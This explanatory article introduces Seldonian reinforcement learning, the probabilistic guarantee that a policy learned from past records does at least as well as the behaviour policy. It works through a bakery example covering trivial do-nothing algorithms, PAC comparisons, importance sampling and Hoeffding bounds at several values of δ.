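# Seldonian reinforcement learning: the guarantee that a learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy

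## The setting and what the guarantee says

Seldonian reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve an existing decision rule using records of its past use, while limiting the probability that the new rule is worse than the old one to a level the user sets. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) began this line of research, and *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) named it after Hari Seldon, an Isaac Asimov character. Philip Thomas explains the name in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, saying that Asimov's robots freeze because their laws require certainty that no human will come to harm, and that Seldon solves this by reasoning about safety in probabilities.

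### Episodes, policies and records

Suppose a baker decides at seven, ten and one o'clock whether to bake another batch of bread or wait. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, one day at the bakery is an *episode*. What the baker knows when she decides (the hour, the weather, the number of loaves left) is the *state*. Her choice to bake or wait is the *action*. The money she makes before the next decision, less the cost of flour and unsold bread, is the *reward*.

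A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The baker's current policy might be to bake four times out of five when fewer than ten loaves remain at ten o'clock, and to wait otherwise.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A day with rewards of 120, 80 and −10 euros has a return of 190 if γ = 1. If γ = 0.9, the second reward counts for nine tenths and the third for 0.81, and the return is 183.90. (The bakery will use γ = 1 from here on. Research papers usually also rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, which is possible whenever rewards are bounded and episodes have a maximum length.)

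Two days under the same policy can turn out very differently, so a single return is a poor measure of a policy. The usual measure is the *expected return*, J(π), the average return over all the episodes π could produce. Suppose it is 180 euros for the baker's present habit.

The formal model is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the expected reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of the starting states, and γ. If the baker knew all of these, she could calculate J for any policy. She knows her own habit and has a ledger, but she doesn't know how her customers would respond to a different habit.

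The policy that produced the ledger is the *behaviour policy*, π_b, and the recorded episodes are the *dataset*, D, which we'll suppose covers 200 days. The algorithm has to learn from this dataset alone, without trying anything out on customers, which is called batch or offline learning. As UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on these algorithms, points out, someone with a new formula for predicting grades can apply it to old students and measure the error, but nobody can test a new policy on old episodes in that way, because a different policy would have produced different episodes. For example, if the baker had baked on a rainy Tuesday when she actually waited, the rest of that day would have gone differently.

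The setting also requires that a policy already be in use. According to the Seldonian Toolkit documentation, these algorithms can improve on current and past policies but cannot supply the first policy for an application.

### The inequality

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define a Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithm as any algorithm *a* that satisfies

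Pr(J(a(D)) ≥ J(π_b)) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the ledger. The algorithm *a* takes a dataset and outputs a policy, so a(D) is the policy it returns for this ledger. J(a(D)) is what the baker would earn per day, on average, under that policy. J(π_b) is the standard to meet, here 180 euros. The user chooses δ, typically 0.05 or 0.01, as the upper limit on the probability that a(D) falls short of the standard. Brunskill (2018) says in plain terms in her Stanford lecture slides, *Batch RL*, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm will not change your policy to a worse one.

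Equality counts as success, so an algorithm that hands back π_b every time qualifies, useless as it is.

The J in the inequality is the true expected return, which may never be observed. All the algorithms use estimates to choose among policies, but the inequality has to hold for the true return with probability 1 − δ. It also has to hold whatever the customers are like. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues allowed a safe algorithm to assume only that the environment is a Markov decision process, or the variant in which the decision-maker sees the state imperfectly. They also required the guarantee to hold for any setting of the algorithm's tuning parameters. An algorithm that needs a further assumption that is reasonable but false, such as that an average follows a normal distribution exactly, is *quasi-Seldonian*, and its guarantee holds only approximately.

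The failure probability δ has to be greater than zero. Any finite dataset might make a worse policy look better by chance, so an algorithm that had to be certain could never justify a change. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* describes the result as paralysis and leaves the user to pick a δ that suits the application.

### What is random

The probability in this inequality is over possible datasets, a point people often get wrong. The 200 days in the ledger are a sample of the days that could have happened. Different customers might have walked in, and the baker's habit involves some chance. Another 200 days would have produced a different D, and the algorithm might have returned a different policy. So D is random, and therefore so is a(D). Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, state that D is the only source of randomness. If the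 algorithm uses random numbers, UMass Amherst's tutorial definition includes them in D.

An invented case makes this concrete. Suppose the algorithm can return only three policies, and that someone who knew everything about the bakery could fill in this table:

| Policy returned | Expected return (euros per day) | Share of possible ledgers on which the algorithm returns it |
|---|---|---|
| Present habit | 180 | 70% |
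| Bake early | 195 | 27% |
| Bake less | 170 | 3% |

The probability that the returned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy is 0.70 + 0.27 = 0.97. The algorithm therefore meets the guarantee at δ = 0.05 but not at δ = 0.01.

The middle column does not depend on the ledger. "Bake less" is worth 170 euros a day whether or not the algorithm ever returns it. The probability that "bake less" is at least as good as the present habit is 0, and for "bake early" it is 1. The baker does not know which number applies to which policy, but her ignorance does not make either probability 0.95. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues, in the supplement to the 2019 paper, reject the formulation that many readers would write down first, which is to choose the best policy π subject to the constraint that π is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With π fixed, that constraint just means "π is safe",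 and nobody knows in advance which policies are safe.

The failure probability δ is therefore a frequency over repeated uses. If 1,000 bakeries, each with its own customers and ledger, run the algorithm once at δ = 0.05, the expected number that end up with a worse policy is at most 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. At δ = 0.01 it is at most 10. The 2019 supplement gives the same interpretation. If many complete datasets are drawn and the algorithm is run on each, at most roughly 100δ% of the results are expected to be bad. The supplement compares this to "probably approximately correct" learning, an older kind of guarantee in which the probability is also taken over the training data.

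The 50 is an upper limit on the average count, so the actual count can be higher. If every bakery's chance of a worse policy were exactly 5%, the count would have a standard deviation of about 7, and 60 worse policies would not be unusual. The 5% limit applies to each run of the algorithm separately. A baker who reruns it every month on fresh data, always at δ = 0.05, could face a chance of up to about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²) of getting at least one worse policy within the year, if the runs are independent.

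### Three things the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns expected return, which is an average over episodes, and a policy can raise the average while making some episodes much worse. Suppose a baker's current policy earns 180 euros every day, and a new policy earns 250 on nine days out of ten and loses 300 on the tenth. The new policy's expected return is 0.9 × 250 − 0.1 × 300 = 195 euros, so it counts as an improvement, even though it would be a bad choice for a baker who could not survive a 300-euro loss.

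In 2017, Thomas and colleagues distinguished the probability that a given solution causes harm, which is a property of the solution, from the probability that the algorithm returns a harmful solution, which is a property of the algorithm. The parameter δ limits only the second. The 2019 supplement gives the example of a neural network that classifies tumours. The user might call a network acceptable if it mistakes a malignant tumour for a benign one at most 0.1% of the time. Then δ limits the chance that the training data lead the algorithm to return a network that makes this mistake more often.

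A user who wants to avoid bad outcomes can write a reward that penalises them heavily, but the guarantee still applies only to the average of that reward. UMass Amherst's list of open problems includes confidence intervals for variance and for the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

The inequality limits the probability that the algorithm returns a policy worse than the behaviour policy, but not how much worse that policy can be. In the table, "bake less" costs the baker 10 euros a day. If it were replaced by a policy that costs her 400, the algorithm would still satisfy the guarantee at δ = 0.05, with the same probability of 0.97.

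*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the expected loss. It starts from a policy known to be safe and a loss for each action, for instance 1 for breaking a rule and 0 for keeping it, and holds the new policy's expected loss at or below a tolerance α. A large loss therefore counts for more than a small one, but there is weaker control over how often a dataset leads to a bad policy. If one dataset in ten led to a policy that breaks the rule half the time, and the other nine to policies that never break it, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is acceptable at α = 0.05. A Seldonian constraint that allowed a violation rate of 5%, with δ = 0.05, would rule that algorithm out, because it exceeds the permitted rate on 10% of datasets. But a Seldonian algorithm could satisfy that constraint and still return, on 5% of datasets,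 a policy that breaks the rule every time. The better bound depends on whether the user is more worried about frequent failures or large ones.

With δ = 0.05, the guarantee is that the algorithm returns a worse policy on at most 5% of ledgers, counting those on which it returns the present habit. So if the baker runs it on her 200 days and gets a new policy, she can't conclude that this policy is 95% likely to be at least as good as her old habit. In the table, the algorithm returns a new policy on 30% of ledgers and a worse one on 3%, so one change in ten is a mistake. An algorithm that returned the present habit on 96% of ledgers and "bake less" on the other 4% would also satisfy the guarantee, though every change it made would be for the worse.

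A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, will find this unsatisfactory, with some reason. The baker has one ledger and one proposed policy. She wants to know how much to trust that policy given the days recorded in that ledger, not how the algorithm would have done on other ledgers that never existed.

Under one version of the guarantee, she can attach 0.95 to a single policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from this version, the "percentile criterion", which Delage and Mannor introduced in 2010. The criterion holds D fixed and treats the environment M as the unknown. When M is drawn from its posterior distribution given D, the policy must perform at least as well as π_b, up to a small allowance ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ. But a posterior needs a prior, a distribution over possible bakeries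 that someone has to supply before looking at the ledger.

In the 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues give two frequentist objections to constraining the belief, given the data, that a solution is safe. First, the set of permitted solutions then changes with the data, which suggests that the constraint does not express the designer's goal, since that goal is not random. Second, and more seriously, a search through many solutions will tend to find ones that look safe only by chance. Suppose 20 policies are all slightly worse than the behaviour policy, and each has a 5% chance of looking safe on a random dataset. If those chances are independent, at least one policy looks safe on 64% of datasets, and an algorithm that returns whatever looks safe is wrong that often. In general, the failure probability can be as large as δ times the number of candidate solutions, or 1 if that product exceeds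 1.

This argument is strong against the measures of belief that the supplement discusses, which include likelihoods and confidence bounds computed for each policy separately, but it is weaker against a proper posterior. If the prior matches how bakeries vary, each posterior probability already accounts for the chance that the data make a policy look better than it is, and picking the best-looking policy does no harm on average over bakeries. It may still do harm at a particular bakery, and the prior may be wrong. So the dispute is about whether anyone can defend a prior for the application, and whether good performance averaged over possible environments is enough. The Seldonian definition needs no prior, and its guarantee applies to every environment separately, but it doesn't answer the baker's own question.

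### Three ways of writing it

The notation has changed over the years, and papers still use all three versions.

In 2015 Thomas and colleagues compared the new policy with a number, ρ₋, that the user picks. An algorithm is safe if the probability that it proposes a policy with performance below ρ₋ is at most δ. In the present notation,

Pr(J(a(D)) < ρ₋) ≤ δ.

With ρ₋ = J(π_b), this is the 2020 inequality written in terms of the complementary event, but the user can choose another value. The baker could set ρ₋ at 171 euros to tolerate a loss of up to 5%, or at 198 to require a gain of at least 10%. Being able to choose ρ₋ also helps because the baker can only estimate J(π_b) from her 200 days' takings. Ozisik and Thomas assume for simplicity that J(π_b) is known, and mention that a user of the earlier form could replace it with a high-confidence upper bound.

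The 2019 form is more general:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here g is a function that assigns a number to every policy, and a positive number means undesirable behaviour. To recover the guarantee about returns, let

g(π) = J(π_b) − J(π).

This is the shortfall of π against the behaviour policy. It is 180 − 195 = −15 for "bake early" and 180 − 170 = 10 for "bake less". The shortfall is zero or negative exactly when J(π) ≥ J(π_b), so g(a(D)) ≤ 0 is the same event as J(a(D)) ≥ J(π_b) for the learned policy a(D).

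The 2019 form adds the freedom to choose a different g, for instance one that counts dangerous outcomes and ignores profit. Thomas and colleagues describe the earlier algorithms as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian ones restricted to a single definition of undesirable behaviour, a fall in the main objective. The 2019 form also allows several constraints, each with its own δ. Each guarantee holds separately, so with two constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the probability of breaking at least one can be as high as 0.10.

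In all three versions the inequality is a condition on the algorithm, and a designer has to prove that the algorithm satisfies it before any user's data arrive. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) puts the condition on the policy instead, restating the 2019 problem as a search for the best policy P subject to Pr(g(P) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. This reverses the inequality on g, although g is still meant to measure undesirable behaviour. It also replaces a(D) with P, which leaves nothing random inside the brackets, so the probability, read literally, can only be 0 or 1.

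## The algorithm that always returns the behaviour policy

Suppose the baker buys software that ignores her ledger and prints out her present habit. In symbols, a(D) = π_b for every dataset D. The proof that this algorithm is Seldonian takes two lines:

J(a(D)) = J(π_b) for every D,

so Pr(J(a(D)) ≥ J(π_b)) = 1 ≥ 1 − δ.

An algorithm that always returns the behaviour policy satisfies the guarantee at every bakery and for every δ from 0 to 1. Ozisik and Thomas call such an algorithm "technically safe" and say their goal is to find safe algorithms that frequently return a better policy.

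Papers often describe the problem in words that the do-nothing algorithm does not satisfy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes the task as finding a policy that improves over the existing one with high probability. The formal conditions tend to be weaker. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) requires the new policy's value to be at least that of the behaviour policy minus an allowance ζ, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Returning π_b meets this for any positive δ, with the whole of ζ to spare. (At δ = 0 no algorithm meets it, because no probability is greater than 1.)

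### Returning no policy at all

Many Seldonian algorithms can also return No Solution Found (NSF), which proposes no new policy and leaves the existing one in use. In the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) points out that an algorithm that always returns NSF is trivially safe under the ρ₋ form of the guarantee. The failure probability is 0 because NSF is not a policy.

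The 2019 form of the guarantee gets the same result by convention. The supplement adds NSF to the set of possible solutions and defines g so that g(NSF) ≤ 0. Then g(a(D)) ≤ 0 for every D, and Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "trivially Seldonian". (The 2017 version by Thomas and colleagues has g(NSF) > 0, which would make NSF a violation. This is presumably a slip, since the same passage says that the algorithm is Seldonian.)

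The baker carries on as before whether she receives NSF or π_b. But when ρ₋ is above J(π_b), only NSF satisfies the constraint. Suppose she demands 198 euros a day and her present habit earns 180. An algorithm that always returns her habit violates the constraint on every ledger, while one that always returns NSF trivially satisfies it. A cautious user can set ρ₋ above J(π_b) without meaning to demand a gain. If the baker doesn't know J(π_b), she might set ρ₋ at a high-confidence upper bound on it, say 186 euros, which her habit doesn't meet.

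### Deploying a policy at random

A worse algorithm also satisfies the guarantee. It ignores the data, returning an arbitrary policy with probability δ and π_b otherwise. The result can be worse than π_b only in the first case, so the probability of a worse policy is at most δ, however bad the arbitrary policy is.

Suppose the arbitrary policy is to bake 300 loaves at one o'clock every day and throw most of them away, for an expected return of −220 euros. If 1,000 bakeries use this algorithm at δ = 0.05, about 50 of them will get this policy. Averaged over the random draw, the expected return is 0.95 × 180 + 0.05 × (−220) = 160 euros a day. So an algorithm can satisfy the constraint while learning nothing and earning 20 euros a day less on average than the behaviour policy.

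Thomas uses a similar example, an algorithm that returns NSF with probability 1 − δ and some policy otherwise. If the user sets ρ₋ higher than any policy can reach, this algorithm is still safe, but every policy it returns is bad.

### Choosing among algorithms that satisfy the constraint

The remedy is to treat the guarantee as a constraint in a larger problem. The *Seldonian optimization problem* of Thomas and colleagues is to

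maximise f(a) over algorithms a in 𝒜,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

Here 𝒜 is the set of algorithms the designer will consider, and f measures how useful each one is. The designer searches over algorithms, whereas ordinary machine learning searches over solutions, for instance for the policy with the highest estimated return. The 2019 supplement says that f should assign low utility to the algorithm that always returns NSF, which gives the designer a reason to look for one that returns NSF less often.

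For the bakery, a natural f is the expected return averaged over possible ledgers, E[J(a(D))], with NSF counted as J(π_b). For the invented algorithm from the previous section, which sometimes returned "bake early" or "bake less", the score is 0.70 × 180 + 0.27 × 195 + 0.03 × 170 = 183.75 euros. All three algorithms below satisfy the guarantee at δ = 0.05:

| Algorithm | Returns a new policy | Returns a worse policy | Share of new policies that are worse | f (euros per day) |
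|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always π_b, or always NSF | 0% | 0% | none returned | 180 |
| Random deployment | 5% | 5% | 100% | 160 |
| The invented learning algorithm | 30% | 3% | 10% | 183.75 |

The do-nothing algorithm comes second, which seems right. If the baker's present habit were already the best possible, the do-nothing algorithm would come first, since no algorithm could score higher. A designer who wants f to favour learning therefore has to average it over a range of bakeries, including some where the present habit can be improved. The 2019 supplement suggests a similar approach for regression, in which the designer can define the problem over a distribution of regression tasks.

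Thomas and colleagues say that finding the algorithm that maximises the objective f is generally intractable. They require an algorithm to satisfy the constraints, but only to attempt to do well on f. In practice, designers prove that an algorithm satisfies the constraints and show by experiment that it does well on f, so a user cannot tell from the label "Seldonian" whether the algorithm will ever propose a change.

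### Solution rate, gain and power

Two measures help fill that gap. The *solution rate* is the probability, over datasets, that the algorithm returns a new policy. The *expected gain* is E[J(a(D))] − J(π_b), which is 3.75 euros a day for the learning algorithm in the table.

The solution rate alone can mislead. Random deployment achieves a rate of δ without using any data, so a rate of 5% at δ = 0.05 is no evidence of learning. If the guarantee includes an allowance ζ, an algorithm could reach 100% by making changes too small to matter. The expected gain can also mislead, because it combines how often the policy changes with how much each change is worth. A gain of 3.75 euros could come from a 15-euro improvement on a quarter of ledgers or a 3.75-euro improvement on all of them.

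Both measures depend on how much data the algorithm gets, so it makes sense to plot them against dataset size. Thomas and colleagues did this for classifiers that predicted whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0. Over 250 trials, they plotted accuracy, the probability of returning a solution and the probability of breaking a fairness constraint. The standard algorithms returned a solution every time, but only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian ones reliably satisfied all five definitions of fairness tested.

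With very little data, an algorithm designed to improve on the behaviour policy can act exactly like one that always returns it. When Thomas and colleagues gave their strictest 2015 method 50 episodes of a standard test problem, it did not change the policy in any of 100 trials. Unlike the do-nothing algorithm, it returns a new policy more often as it gets more data.

An algorithm that always returns the behaviour policy lacks what statisticians call *power*. Thomas treats the decision to accept a new policy as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the policy falls short of the standard. A Type 1 error is accepting a policy that does fall short, and power is the probability of accepting a policy that is good enough. A test that never rejects the null hypothesis makes no Type 1 errors but has zero power. Statisticians usually fix the error rate and then look for a test with as much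 power as possible. The Seldonian optimization problem has the same structure, with δ as the error rate and f in place of power.

### How many of the changes can be harmful

The solution rate also determines how much the guarantee tells a user who has just received a new policy. Call the rate s, and let the standard be J(π_b). Neither π_b nor NSF counts as worse than the standard, so the algorithm can do harm only when it returns a new policy. By the definition of conditional probability,

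Pr(worse | new policy returned) = Pr(worse) / s ≤ δ / s.

With δ = 0.05 and a solution rate of 10%, this bound is one half. Out of 1,000 bakeries, about 100 would change their policy, and up to 50 of those could get a worse one. The bound is one in six at a solution rate of 30% and about one in eighteen at 90%. At 5% or below, the bound rules out nothing, and random deployment shows that every change can be harmful.

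An algorithm doesn't have to be perverse for a high share of its changes to be harmful. Suppose an algorithm proposes one candidate policy per ledger and then tests it. Suppose also that 90% of candidates are worse than π_b, and the test wrongly accepts 5% of those, while the other 10% are better, and the test accepts half of those. The algorithm then returns a worse policy on 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of ledgers and a better one on 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. Its solution rate is 9.5%, and 47% of its changes are harmful, even though the test has the intended error rate of 5%.

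The baker would find it hard to control this share by choosing δ. If she wanted at most 5% of changes to be harmful and the solution rate were 30%, she would need δ = 0.015. But a smaller δ requires stronger evidence, which lowers the solution rate, so she would have to lower δ again. She also doesn't know the solution rate, because it depends on her customers, and from a single run she learns only whether this ledger produced a change. She could estimate the rate by simulating bakeries like her own, but the estimate would be only as good as the simulation.

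In practice the share is often lower than δ / s. The 2019 supplement notes that the inequalities behind the strict algorithms hold for any distribution and so tend to be overly conservative. The true probability of a worse policy can therefore be far below δ. The 2015 conference paper called the method "high confidence policy improvement", but Thomas renamed it "safe policy improvement" in his dissertation because the old name wrongly implied that an improvement would occur with high confidence.

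### Why δ = 0 leaves only the old policy

The algorithm that always returns the behaviour policy π_b satisfies the guarantee at δ = 0, and almost no other algorithm does. Suppose an algorithm returns a new policy π′ when it receives a particular dataset d, and that π′ is worse than π_b in some possible environment where d occurs with probability p > 0. In that environment, the algorithm returns a worse policy with probability at least p, so it fails the guarantee at δ = 0.

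At δ = 0, an algorithm may change the policy only on ledgers that could never occur at any bakery where the change would do harm. There are hardly any such ledgers when customers come and go at random. With a positive δ, the algorithm can also change the policy on ledgers that could occur at such bakeries, as long as their total probability at each one is at most δ.

The formulas show the same thing. One common lower bound on expected return, which Ozisik and Thomas use, subtracts a margin proportional to √ln(1/δ) from the estimate. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million only about doubles the margin, but it grows without limit as δ approaches 0 and is infinite at δ = 0.

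The exceptions require information that is not in the ledger. If the baker knew that every day was identical and that her habit earned exactly 180 euros on average, a single recorded day of 190 euros would prove that repeating that day's decisions is better. If she knew that no policy could earn less than her habit, she could switch to any other policy without risking a loss. A general-purpose Seldonian algorithm cannot rely on either fact, because its guarantee must also hold in environments where they are false.

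### When keeping the old policy does harm

Doing nothing has been useless but harmless so far, because the baker's habit earns a decent living. If the habit lost 40 euros a day instead, the do-nothing algorithm would still satisfy the guarantee, even if she went bankrupt. Setting ρ₋ to zero, so that any new policy has to break even, would not prevent this, because the algorithm could still return NSF every time and she would keep losing money. Only f can measure the losses that come from returning NSF.

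Caution also delays improvements when the old policy is good. Suppose "bake early" is worth 15 euros a day more than the present habit, and the algorithm needs another 200 days of records before it will accept the change. The wait costs the baker 3,000 euros. That may be reasonable if some of the policies the algorithm screens out would lose her 400 euros a day, but not if the worst of them would lose her 10. The user has to consider the size of the possible loss when choosing δ, because the guarantee does not depend on it.

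Other applications have no old policy. The 2019 supplement says that NSF suits problems where returning it does not cause bad behaviour, which is usually the case when an existing mechanism already makes the decisions. In the 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the algorithm could have returned that mechanism, so a doctor's unwritten judgement could serve as the fallback. But they concede that the Seldonian formulation may not be viable where someone has to make a decision other than NSF.

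For a new patient with no treatment plan, leaving the illness untreated is a policy, and its expected return may be very low. Defining g(NSF) ≤ 0 counts this outcome as acceptable without evidence that it is.

### The contrast with PAC guarantees

The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees mentioned earlier do exclude the do-nothing algorithm. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines an algorithm as (ε, δ)-PAC if, after a specified number of episodes, it has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a policy whose value is within ε of optimal. Suppose the best policy for the bakery earns 230 euros a day and ε is 10. A PAC algorithm must then return a policy worth at least 220 euros a day with probability at least 1 − δ. The do-nothing algorithm fails because it always returns the behaviour policy, which earns 180. It would fail at any bakery where the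 behaviour policy's value is more than ε below the best policy's.

Neither guarantee implies the other. If the baker's habit earned 228 euros a day, a PAC algorithm could replace it on every ledger with a policy that earned 221 and still meet its guarantee, because 221 is within ε of optimal. A Seldonian algorithm could make this change, which loses 7 euros a day, on at most a fraction δ of ledgers.

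Finding a near-optimal policy takes far more data than finding one that is no worse than the behaviour policy. Steier gives the number of episodes needed in a finite Markov decision process as roughly SAH³/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of decisions per episode. With 60 states, two actions, three decisions a day, rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 60 × 2 × 27 / 0.01 = 324,000 days, or nearly 900 years of trading. This is only a rough guide because it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The rate also assumes that the algorithm can experiment, which would mean selling bread under some bad policies.

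Thomas made a similar comparison in his 2015 dissertation. On a small grid problem, a PAC algorithm from 2012 needed about 10¹⁷ time steps for its guarantee, whereas the dissertation's methods produced a high-confidence improvement after about 10³. The comparison somewhat overstates the safe methods' advantage, because their guarantees are much weaker.

When the algorithm has only a fixed dataset, more computation cannot make up for missing records. If the baker has never baked at one o'clock on a rainy day, she cannot learn from her ledger what would happen if she did. PAC results for this setting therefore assume that the data cover the states a good policy would visit, and Steier advises against deploying a new policy when coverage is poor. A Seldonian algorithm's guarantee does not need this assumption, because the algorithm can return NSF.

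Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, offers something in between. It runs the current policy to collect data, computes a new policy, runs the current one again to evaluate the new one, and then either adopts the new policy or stops. According to Thomas, if the current policy is far enough from optimal, this method guarantees with high probability that the policy will change and that it will improve. It can guarantee a change because it specifies in advance how much data to collect. That amount is large. On the dissertation's grid problem, the method needed more episodes for a single improvement than Thomas's algorithms needed to get close to the optimal policy.

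## Testing one new policy: a worked example with three values of delta

Before a Seldonian algorithm replaces the behaviour policy, it runs a safety test. It estimates the new policy's expected return from the old records, subtracts a margin for sampling error, and accepts the new policy only if the result is at least J(π_b), the behaviour policy's expected return. A smaller δ requires a larger margin, so passing the test takes more data. For a one-step decision, we can calculate by hand how much more.

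### Estimating one policy's return from another's records

Suppose the baker gives each customer a taste of one loaf, rye (action A) or sourdough (action B), and notes whether the customer buys. Each customer is an episode with a single action, and the return is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. Until now she has tossed a coin to choose the loaf. Rye leads to a sale 50% of the time and sourdough 70%, so J(π_b) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60. She knows the 0.60 from years of sales, but she doesn't know the rate for either loaf.

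She is considering a new policy, π′, that offers sourdough to 90% of customers. Its expected return is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68, but she has to estimate this from records in which only half the customers tasted sourdough.

*Importance sampling* corrects the proportions. Rye would come up 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as often under π′ as it did under the coin, and sourdough 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as often. These ratios are the importance weights. The baker multiplies each customer's return by the weight of the loaf that the customer tasted:

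| Loaf and outcome | Share of customers in the records | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye, sale | 25% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Rye, no sale | 25% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sourdough, sale | 35% | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Sourdough, no sale | 15% | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The expected weighted return is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 1.8 = 0.68, which is J(π′).

This works for longer episodes too. The probability of an episode h is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and probabilities of states and rewards, which depend on the customers. The customers' part is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio Pr(h | π′) / Pr(h | π_b). What remains is the weight w(h), the product of π′(a|s) / π_b(a|s) over the steps of the episode, and the baker can calculate it without knowing anything about her customers. If R(h) is the return, the expected weighted return under π_b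 is

Σ Pr(h | π_b) × [Pr(h | π′) / Pr(h | π_b)] × R(h) = Σ Pr(h | π′) × R(h) = J(π′).

So the weighted return is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the ledgers π_b could produce equals the true value. Any single weighted return may be far off, and none in the table is close to 0.68.

### What the baker has to know

She has to know the probabilities with which π_b chose its actions. Suppose she thinks her coin is fair when it actually picks sourdough 60% of the time, and suppose the two loaves sell equally well, each to 60% of customers. The new policy is then worth the same as the old one. But with the wrong weights, her estimate tends towards 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.8 × 0.6 = 0.696. More data won't correct this error, and with enough customers she will accept an improvement that doesn't exist. She can partly check for this by averaging the weights. Thomas proves that their expected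 value is 1 when the new policy takes no action that π_b never takes, but in this ledger they would average 1.16.

The ledger has no record of actions that π_b never took. If π′ offered a new spelt loaf to 20% of customers, the estimate would count those customers as lost sales. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that its lower bound still holds in this case. The estimate is too low on average, so the error is on the safe side, but a good policy may never pass the test. This argument requires returns that are never negative. If returns can be negative, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) prescribes using a known lower limit to shift and rescale them before applying the bound.

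Steier points out that evaluating one policy requires records only of the situations that policy would lead to, not those the best policy would lead to.

### Hoeffding's bound at three values of δ

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to n independent values that all lie between 0 and some limit b. Ozisik and Thomas use it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

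J(π′) ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where X̄ is the average weighted return. In the bakery b = 1.8, the largest value in the table above. The policy passes if the right-hand side is at least 0.60.

Suppose that X̄ comes out at exactly its expected value, 0.68. The margin can then be at most 0.08, and solving for n gives

n ≥ (1.8 / 0.08)² × ln(1/δ) / 2 ≈ 253 × ln(1/δ).

| δ | Lower bound after 1,000 customers, if X̄ = 0.68 | Customers needed, if X̄ = 0.68 | Customers needed for a 90% chance of passing |
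|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.610 | 759 | about 1,660 |
| 0.01 | 0.594 | 1,166 | about 2,240 |
| 0.001 | 0.574 | 1,749 | about 3,030 |

With 1,000 customers, the baker would adopt the new policy at δ = 0.05 and keep the coin at the other two values. The third column gives the new policy roughly even odds of passing, because X̄ falls below 0.68 about half the time. A baker who wants to be fairly sure that a good policy will pass needs the last column, which I calculated with a normal approximation.

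Lowering δ takes relatively few extra customers because large errors quickly become rare as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that X̄ exceeds its expected value by t or more to exp(−2nt²/b²). With t = 0.08, every 583 extra customers divide that limit by ten, so the required n grows only with ln(1/δ). A smaller gain takes many more customers to confirm because t is squared. If sourdough sold to 60% of tasters instead of 70%, the gain would be 0.04 instead of 0.08, and the baker would need 3,034 customers at δ = 0.05, four times as many. With about 3,500 customers, she could have tested the original gain at δ = 0.000001.

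Hoeffding's bound is also conservative. Suppose again that both loaves sell to 60% of customers, so the new policy gains nothing. By the normal approximation, it passes a test on 759 customers about 0.3% of the time, compared with the 5% the baker allowed for. A slightly worse policy passes even less often.

### Choosing δ

One way to choose δ is to compare how much the baker would lose by waiting with how much she would lose by a mistake. Suppose she has 100 customers a day, earns 3 euros per sale, and would notice a bad policy after 30 days. Her coin yields 0.60, and the new policy's expected return could be as low as 0.28 (if everyone bought after tasting rye and only 20% after sourdough). The difference would cost her 96 euros a day, or 2,880 euros over the 30 days. At δ = 0.05, her expected loss from a mistake is at most 5% of this, or 144 euros. At 0.01 it is at most 29 euros, and at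 0.001 at most 3 euros.

If the new policy is as good as she hopes, each day of waiting costs her 24 euros. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 407 more customers, or about 98 euros of delay, and removes up to 115 euros of expected loss. Lowering it again to 0.001 costs another 140 euros and removes at most 26 euros of expected loss. On these figures she would choose 0.01. The calculation overstates the danger, since a policy as bad as 0.28 would almost never pass, but it lets her compare delay and risk in euros.

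Thomas proposes a "risk quantification plot", which shows the lower bound for every value of δ. For the baker's 1,000 customers, the plot would cross 0.60 at δ ≈ 0.019. The plot shows how strong the evidence is, but the baker has to fix δ before looking at it. If she uses the plot to pick a δ that lets the policy pass, the guarantee no longer holds at that δ.

### Long episodes

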